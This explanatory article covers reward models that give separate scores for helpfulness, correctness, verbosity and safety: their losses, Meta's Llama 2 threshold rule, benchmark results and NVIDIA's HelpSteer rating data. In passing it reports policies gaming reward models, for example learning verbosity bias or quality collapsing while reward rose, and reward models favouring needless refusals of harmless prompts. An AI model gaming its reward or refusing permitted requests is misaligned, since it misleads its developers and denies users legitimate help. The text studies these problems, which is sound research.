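# Reward models with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety

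## How a reward model scores an answer, and why some give several scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how a person would judge the answer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped produce OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

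Most reward models return one number per answer, but some return a separate score for each named quality (an attribute), such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity or safety. Training still needs a single number, so a further step joins the attribute scores into a combined score. This step determines how the attributes trade off against each other, but it is easier to overlook than the separate scores, which an outsider can read.

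### From human judgments to a trained policy

Training a reward model usually starts with people comparing answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, or marks on a scale how much better it is. Each comparison yields a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers then copy the language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small layer that outputs one number. They train the copy until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

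The language model that learns from these scores is the policy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, write its training goal as a maximisation:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer written by the policy, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over many such pairs. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting model. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so the policy can learn what the labellers cared about only through r. If r is higher for long answers regardless of their quality (verbosity bias), the policy will learn to write long answers.

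Reward models are also used outside training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

### What the labels keep and what they lose

Developers train reward models with one of two main losses. A loss is a measure of error that training tries to make small.

Bradley-Terry training works on pairs. It borrows a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on their scores:

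P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If both answers get the same score, the model assigns the chosen one a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the other answer's.

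The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, so the scores have no fixed zero or natural range. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that its best model of this kind gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on one benchmark. A score of −5 from that model is hard to interpret without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

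Regression training works on ratings instead. A rater gives each answer a number for each attribute, and the model learns to predict those numbers. With k attributes, predictions r1 to rk and human ratings h1 to hk, the loss for one answer is the sum of squared errors:

loss = (r1 − h1)² + ... + (rk − hk)²

These predictions are meaningful on their own. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale NVIDIA used, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful.

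A plain pairwise label records which of two answers was preferred, but not by how much or why. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. Developers often convert such ratings into pairwise labels. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, and the label doesn't show whether the rejected answer was dishonest or merely unhelpful.

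Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better. NVIDIA's annotators rated answers separately and then compared them. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they showed a consistent preference for one answer 45.5% of the time.

Accuracy gives no strong reason to choose one loss over the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models with both losses on the same prompts and answers. Plain Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5 on RewardBench, the benchmark described below. Their annotators had also marked each preference as slight, clear or strong, and multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly raised the score to 92.7. Regression on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher, at 93.0. They concluded that the annotation format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. For an auditor, regression has the practical advantage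 that its outputs are on a scale people defined in advance.

### Heads, backbone and the weighted sum

A reward model that gives several scores usually has a single large network, the backbone, which reads the prompt and the answer together and produces a long list of numbers called features. A separate head for each attribute then turns these features into a score. In the simplest case, a head multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. Wang, Xiong and colleagues take the features from the backbone's last layer at the final token (the last word or word fragment) of the answer, and their heads form a table of coefficients with one column for each attribute.

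Producing several scores adds little compute, because the backbone does nearly all the computation and runs only once per answer. Every head therefore uses the same features. If those features carry a strong signal for length, the correctness head can use it as easily as the verbosity head can.

The standard way to get from k scores to one is a weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + ... + wk rk

Each r is an attribute score, each w is the weight on that attribute, and R is the combined score. Take two answers to the same prompt and a model with two heads:

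| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Put weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety. Then

R(A) = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

R(B) = 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

The two answers score equally when 0.7w = 0.4, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57. At w = 0.5, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. At w = 0.6, A wins by 0.70 to 0.68. Each head gives the same scores at both values of w, but a policy trained at w = 0.6 would move towards answers like A, while one trained at w = 0.5 would move towards answers like B.

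The ratio of the weights determines how much helpfulness is needed to offset a loss in safety. A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.4 on safety, so it ranks higher only if the helpfulness weight is more than 4/3 of the safety weight. This threshold depends on the scale each head uses. If the safety scale were twice as wide, with 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, the ranking would flip at w = 8/11, about 0.73, even though the underlying judgments were the same. A published list of weights is therefore hard to interpret without the range of each head.

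Instead of combining the scores with fixed weights, a developer can write a rule with thresholds, let users set the weights, or train a gate, which is a small network that reads the prompt and outputs weights for it. The nineteen-score model ArmoRM uses a gate.

### Why developers wanted separate scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, give the fullest case for using several scores. In their example, a reward model gives an answer a high score, 40% of which comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. With a single number, nobody would notice. With separate scores, the developer could see the verbosity bias and shift the weights so that the score rests entirely on helpfulness. Their other main argument is that regression on several attributes keeps the 1-to-5 ratings, which are lost when the data is converted into pairs.

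They also argue that the right tradeoff varies with the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when someone wants help with a maths problem.

The 40/60 case is a thought experiment that assumes the helpfulness score actually measures helpfulness. If the head producing that score has learned to reward length, moving all the weight onto it leaves the length bias in place, now labeled as helpfulness. The argument about detail is stronger, because the ratings contain more information than the pairs made from them.

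The more recent *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a single score squeezes many human preferences into one opaque number, but it does not use separate heads. Instead, a general-purpose language model judges each pair of answers. The model writes a set of weighted criteria for the pair, following a written guideline that people can edit, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to 2. Readers can inspect every criterion in plain words, which is a real improvement over a column of coefficients. But the system still combines the verdicts into a weighted average, and the language model proposes new weights for each pair.

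### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most systems in this field have a published accuracy on RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each of its 2,985 items contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The items fall into four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. People can check why one answer is better. In the coding part, one program is correct and the other has a bug. In much of the safety part, one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the better answer has the higher score, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

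Some 2024 results include a fifth category, made up of older test sets and counted at half weight, and others leave it out. This changes scores enough to confuse comparisons. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model scores 92.0 in *HelpSteer2* (2024), which excludes the older sets, and 89.3 in the ArmoRM paper, which includes them. ArmoRM's own score of 89.0 also includes them.

RewardBench scores soon clustered near the top of the scale, and they were poor predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

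*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that real users asked chatbots, whereas the first version mostly reused existing test sets. On most of the benchmark, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench.

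The first four rows below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which lists results on both benchmarks. The last row comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Output per answer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 2024 | nineteen scores, then one | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 2024 | one score | 93.9 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 2025 | one score | 96.4 | 84.1 |
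| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, larger training set | 2025 | one score | 97.8 | 86.5 |
| Skill-RM | 2026 | verdict from a judge with written criteria | not given | 85.0 |

Skill-RM rises to 86.0 when the judge also gets material specific to each question. The same underlying language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores 81.1 as a plain judge. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the rubric system of Jia and colleagues reached 84.0 with that model as its judge. So a model that scored 89 or 92 on the first RewardBench, which was impressive in mid-2024, has since fallen well behind. The Skywork model is still used as a strong reward model, for example in the training experiments of *PoEM* (2026).

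Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, using 26 million carefully filtered pairs for the standard version, and the models beat every older multi-score model in the comparison. This is further evidence against the hope that separate scores would bring accuracy. The case for several scores now rests mainly on what people can learn from them and do with them.

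Even scores on the newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, only partly predict how well a reward model works in training. Malik and colleagues found that these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results across 113 reward models. In full policy training, though, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high-scoring reward models produced poor ones because they derived from a different starting model than the policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar results on benchmarks including RewardBench 2. The quality of the policy trained on one of them collapsed while its reward kept rising.

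### Three questions to ask of each system

Both benchmarks test only the final ranking, so they can't show whether each separate score measures what its name suggests. A model could do well on either benchmark with a "correctness" score that mostly tracks how confident an answer sounds, as long as the combined score ranks the answers correctly.

A head may not measure what its label says, because the label is only the heading under which raters entered their scores. If raters tended to give longer answers higher marks for correctness, the correctness head will have learned some of that tendency too. One test is to change a single property of an answer, for example by padding it with empty sentences, and see which scores change. A similar problem arises with reward models that explain their judgments in words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a model choosing between two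 answers can pick the right one after writing an unreliable critique, and ordinary training then rewards the critique along with the choice.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of each head's scores, as the example with the doubled safety scores showed, and on how much the heads overlap in what they measure. If helpfulness scores rise with length, setting the verbosity weight to zero does not remove the effect of length from the combined score.

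A researcher may set a weight by hand, or try many values and keep the one with the best benchmark result. An algorithm may instead fit the weight to thousands of preferences, in which case no person decided how much a gain in helpfulness should count against a loss in safety. The user may also choose the weight. Here, a system is auditable if an outsider can find out what each head measures, what each weight does and who or what set it.

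## Llama 2: separate helpfulness and safety scores joined by a written rule

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that includes chat assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) describe training the assistants with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model has its own backbone and outputs a single score. A written rule picks which score to use for each answer, so the two are not combined with weights.

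### Why Meta trained two reward models

Detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them, but unsafe. A reward model that scores both helpfulness and safety has to detect prompts meant to elicit something dangerous, as well as judge which answer is better. Touvron and colleagues thought this could confuse a single network.

Meta cited earlier work at Anthropic to support using two networks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share about harmlessness from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. But the conflict was smaller in larger models. When the weight on the harmlessness loss went from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy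 fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Meta's models were near the large end of that range, so this is weak evidence that it needed two networks.

Separating the qualities also let Meta give its annotators specific instructions for each. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall judgment. This higher agreement is a reason to collect separate labels, but it doesn't require separate networks, because the same labels could train two heads on one backbone.

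### What each network learned from

Meta's annotators produced about 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, they wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. For the safety comparisons, they also recorded which answers were safe. Both were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe, because they believed people would prefer safer answers. This exclusion gave safety priority in the training data before any rule combined the scores.

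Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety data and public datasets. The safety model used 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons mainly improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe.

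Both reward models used Bradley-Terry training, but the loss subtracted a margin from the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Stronger preferences got larger margins, which pushed the scores further apart. The margin raised average helpfulness accuracy by only about half a point, and Meta dropped it from the reward model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The safety model had an extra loss term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. This term had a much larger effect, raising the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

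Touvron and colleagues then ran each network on both of Meta's test sets. The last two columns cover only pairs in which the annotator marked one answer as significantly better.

| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs | Clear helpfulness pairs | Clear safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 80.7% | 89.9% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 94.3% |

The safety model was much worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, but the helpfulness model came within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety. So a network trained on a broad mix of data could do fairly well at both. But on clear safety pairs, the safety model had an error rate of 5.7%, against 10.1% for the helpfulness model. The comparison doesn't show how a single network would have done with a data mix chosen for both goals.

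### The rule and its threshold

Call the safety score S and the helpfulness score H. Both lie between 0 and 1. The combined score R is

R = S, if the prompt carries a safety tag or if S < 0.15

R = H, otherwise

Meta put the tag on prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. For every other prompt, the threshold acts as a backstop.

Two rescaling steps follow. The first applies the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto a range without limits, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and scores near either end move far apart. The second is whitening, which conventionally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

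On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it (a recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, the helpfulness score would set the reward for the other 45%.

The precision figure probably doesn't carry over to everyday prompts. Going by the shares above, about 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 5% of its safe answers also scored below 0.15. If that rate held for everyday prompts too, and 1 in 100 answers to them was unsafe, about nine in ten answers below the threshold would be false alarms. The true share is likely lower, since safe answers to innocent questions should be easier to recognise, but a test on adversarial prompts can't confirm this.

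### Two answers worked through the rule

Touvron and colleagues give the helpfulness and safety scores for two answers on which their reward models disagreed. One answer explains how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up. The other refuses to help a car dealer cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The last two columns show R and, after the arrow, its logit before whitening.

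| Answer | S | H | With a safety tag | Without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi scheme explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 → −1.32 | 0.98 → 3.89 |
| Refusal to the car dealer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 → 2.94 | 0.20 → −1.39 |

If the prompt has no tag, the Ponzi explanation clears the threshold by 0.06 and gets a very high reward, but the same text gets a low reward if the prompt is tagged. The refusal gets a high reward only if the prompt is tagged. Otherwise, its safety score of 0.95 is above the threshold, so the helpfulness score applies and training pushes the policy away from refusing.

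If the threshold were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the Ponzi explanation would get the low reward even without a tag. The reward also jumps sharply at the threshold. For an untagged answer with H = 0.98, the logit is −1.74 if the safety score is 0.149 and 3.89 if it is 0.151.

An answer whose safety score is below the threshold can still outrank a safe one, because the rule treats scores from two different networks as if they shared a scale. For example, an untagged prompt might have two answers, one with a safety score of 0.14 and one that is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.10. Their combined scores are 0.14 and 0.10, so the answer that failed the safety check ranks higher.

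### What an outsider can check

The priorities in this rule are easier to read than those in a list of weights, because the reader doesn't need to know the spread of each score. On a tagged prompt, no gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss in safety. On an untagged prompt, the safety score has no effect above 0.15, so an answer that scores 0.99 for safety has no advantage over one that scores 0.16.

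Meta also published an outline of the safety guidelines its annotators used to decide whether an answer was unsafe. The guidelines cover criminal activity, hateful and harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. Readers can therefore see where they disagree with Meta, for example about how freely a chatbot should answer medical questions.

The tags are much harder to check, because Touvron and colleagues don't give the list of tagged prompts, their share of the total or the test for applying a tag. Yet the tag alone reversed the outcome for both answers above. Meta tested for needless refusals with a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". If that name led to the prompt being tagged, the answer would be judged on safety alone.

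The Llama 2 paper also doesn't explain why Meta chose a threshold of 0.15, though it reports the resulting precision and recall. According to the paper, the safety model caught about 90% of unsafe answers at a threshold of 0.5, but 55% at 0.15. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but presumably flagged more safe ones too, so Meta had to decide how many missed unsafe answers to accept for each false alarm avoided.

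Later systems kept the sorting of prompts and dropped the threshold. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, assign each general query to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the answer. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but paired each reward model with its own set of prompts. The weights therefore set how strongly training pushes on each set of prompts. They don't trade helpfulness against safety within an answer, because the sorting again determines which of the two counts.

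### Testing whether the two goals interfere

Meta argued for two networks on the grounds that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other in a single network. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this directly in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained each of six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons and on both. With three random seeds for each combination of model and training data, this gave 54 reward models, each with a single output. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Bai and colleagues collected.

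The tests came from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style. Tanwar and Atanasova counted chat and reasoning tasks as helpfulness and safety tasks as harmlessness. Their main measure, retention, takes all the items that at least one of the two single-goal models got right and asks what share the mixed model also got right:

retention = |mixed ∩ (helpful ∪ harmless)| / |helpful ∪ harmless|

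Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. It was highest for simple behaviour, at 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusals of offensive requests. It was only about 0.24 on some adversarial tasks, where the worse answer looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction.

These figures overstate interference. They compare the mixed model with two models at once, as if someone always knew which one to ask. Some of the two models' correct answers were also lucky guesses, particularly on tasks with four answer choices, and no other model would be expected to repeat them. Even a retrained copy of the same model would score below 1.

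Plain accuracy gives a milder picture. Averaged over the six base models, mixed training lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 1 point, from 51.3% to 50.4%. The loss on harmlessness tasks was about 10 points, but it varied widely:

| Base model | Trained on harmlessness only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 69.3% | 50.7% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 71.1% | 62.8% |
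| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 70.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 70.5% | 58.9% |

In the SmolLM2 family the loss nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters, which fits what Bai and colleagues saw in 2022. GPT-2 doesn't show the same steady trend.

Reward models with equal average scores can still behave very differently. The largest SmolLM2 model trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal for 99.7% of dangerous requests, but it preferred the helpful answer for only 4.4% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The mixed version scored 69.0% and 68.1% on the same two tests, so it favoured refusals much less often for both kinds of prompt. Whether that makes it a better reward model depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a dangerous answer. Meta had to make the same judgment when it set its threshold.

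### Looking for the conflict inside the network

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the parts of the network where the goals conflict. A neuron here is one unit in a network's inner layers, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant comparisons.

To check that these neurons mattered, they set the neurons' activations to zero (ablation) and measured the change in accuracy. Without its top neurons, the harmlessness model lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness model lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks.

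The top neurons of the two single-goal models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. Two lists of 100 with that overlap would have about 67 neurons in common. Random lists with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by 30%, which would be about 46 in common for lists of 100.

Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found on only one of the two lists lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. At 50% overlap, there are about twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either list, which explains only part of the difference.

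Ablation shows that the shared neurons matter, but they could hold features that both goals need, such as whether an answer makes sense. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the helpfulness model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell, then did the same with the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

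On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. This is good evidence that, for safety judgments, the two single-goal models use many of the same neurons in ways that push the mixed model in opposite directions. The evidence for such a conflict is weak on helpfulness tasks, where the average was close to zero (−0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons).

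### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion, and the conflict was already weakening at the largest SmolLM2 sizes. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether Meta needed two networks.

Some of the conflict may also come from the dataset. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two answers, so the other became the preferred answer however bad it was. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of these preferred answers. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations, while 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model that learns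 to favour broken answers will conflict with helpfulness more than safety requires. Under Meta's guidelines, by contrast, a safe answer should address the danger, explain the risk and add further information where possible.

Every reward model in the study also had a single output, so the study did not test separate heads on a shared backbone, the design ArmoRM uses for its safety score.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests separate heads in a 7-billion-parameter reward model for answers about images. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and proposed how to weight the two ratings for each question. A network with one head, trained on the combined score, ranked 79.1% of validation pairs correctly. A network with two heads and a weighted output, all trained together, reached 96.3%. Its separate scores were 94.6% accurate for helpfulness and 92.6%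 for harmlessness.

This suggests that one backbone can serve both goals if each has its own head. But the two-headed network also had more information to learn from, because it was trained on both ratings, while the single-headed network was trained only on their combination. The validation labels came from the same GPT-4o process as the training labels, so the high scores partly reflect how well the network learned GPT-4o's labeling patterns. Wen and colleagues also didn't test a pair of fully separate networks like Meta's, so we can't tell from their experiment whether Llama 2's second backbone justified the extra computation.

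## HelpSteer and HelpSteer2: what the human raters scored

Meta's annotators compared pairs of answers, but regression training needs a rating for each attribute. NVIDIA collected such ratings in two public datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, and trained reward models on them.

Pairwise preferences don't record what makes an answer helpful. To capture this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had people rate each answer in *HelpSteer* for overall helpfulness and for four specific attributes: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

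### Prompts, answers and raters

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,459, about half from the contractor Scale AI and the rest from templates | 10,681, over 95% from ShareGPT, a site where people share ChatGPT conversations |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Sources of answers | one NVIDIA model | NVIDIA models (86%), Mixtral-8x7B (8%), human writers (6%) |
| Rated answers | 37,120 | 21,362 |
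| Raters | about 200, all in the US | about 1,000, all in the US |
| Raters per answer | 1 | at least 3 |
| Average answer length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

Many HelpSteer prompts came with a long text to summarise, rewrite or search for information. HelpSteer2 is closer to everyday chatbot use, and about 29% of its prompts are conversations with several turns. NVIDIA removed prompts containing code or languages other than English, because the raters weren't qualified to judge the answers.

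HelpSteer's raters scored each answer independently of the others. For HelpSteer2, raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, and NVIDIA found that this gave better calibrated scores.

### What a 0 and a 4 mean

Raters scored each attribute on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The definitions below summarize their guidelines, which are nearly the same for both datasets.

| Attribute | 0 | 4 |
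|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless; misses what the user wanted | Extremely helpful; fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, irrelevant, or doesn't attempt the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | Language of an expert in the field |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Long, wordy or very detailed for what the prompt asked |

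Raters judge verbosity against what the user would expect, so two equally long answers can get different scores. An answer to a yes-or-no question is succinct if it is a plain "yes" and verbose if it restates the question and explains itself.

Also, unlike with the other attributes, a 4 for complexity or verbosity isn't inherently better than a 0. These ratings describe the answer, so whoever combines the scores has to decide whether more of either is good.

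HelpSteer's correctness rating covers both whether an answer is accurate and whether it does the task. One training example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The first answer only copies the passage's opening sentence. That sentence contains no error, but the answer gets only 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A head trained on these ratings therefore learns a mixture of accuracy and completeness.

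### How NVIDIA raised agreement between raters

*HelpSteer2* measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | First ratings | After changes to the process | After final filtering |
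|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The kappa for coherence is low because nearly every answer was coherent, not because raters were further apart on it. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, so even randomly matched ratings would have been close, and kappa had little room to rise. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two raters of the same answer typically differed by 0.7 to 1 point on every attribute. For coherence, a gap of that size is as large as most of the real differences between answers, so a coherence head has little to learn.

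Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions. For example, NVIDIA and Scale AI settled whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. The rest came from filtering the ratings. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. NVIDIA then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI removed raters it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. NVIDIA also dropped any prompt for which the remaining helpfulness ratings of either answer still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

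Dropping the ratings that are furthest apart raises kappa even if nobody rates more carefully. Suppose five people rate an answer's helpfulness as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The three closest ratings, 3, 4 and 4, average 3.67, whereas all five average 2.4. The answer enters the dataset with a high score and apparent agreement among raters, although two of the five found it nearly useless.

### Error or a difference in taste

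The filter removed those two raters' scores whether they had misread the question or wanted a different kind of answer. NVIDIA acknowledged that some disagreement reflects personal preference and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several of the HelpSteer2 researchers, restored the excluded ratings and examined what raters had disagreed about. They called a pair of answers diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference, meaning a gap of 2 points or more. They found that 24% of pairs were diverging, and that 15% of pairs had raters with strong preferences on both sides.

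Three of the researchers then labelled why raters disagreed on 50 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the pairs, formatting in 32%, unclear prompts in 22% and aesthetic taste in 22%. Errors in the answers played a part in 24%. The sample is small, but the differences are large enough that carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

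Since the last filter removed only about 10% of the samples, more than half of the diverging pairs must have survived it, with the disagreement hidden in a single score. Reward models trained on such scores don't recover it. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by regression on the aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings. When raters agreed on the better answer, the model's predicted scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was nearly as large, at 1.34.

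### Why helpfulness and correctness almost coincide

Separate ratings are useful only insofar as each adds information the others don't. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 would mean the two ratings rise and fall exactly together.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
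| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness ratings (the square of the correlation between the two). Wang, Dong and colleagues found that adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this share only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%.

One explanation for the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is that a wrong answer is rarely useful. NVIDIA explains the increase in HelpSteer2 similarly, saying that once almost every answer is coherent, factual accuracy determines which ones are helpful. The guidelines also contribute, because an answer that doesn't attempt the task scores 0 on correctness by definition and is unlikely to score well on helpfulness. Using several raters per answer probably also raised the correlation, because averaging their scores removes some of the random error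 that would otherwise weaken it.

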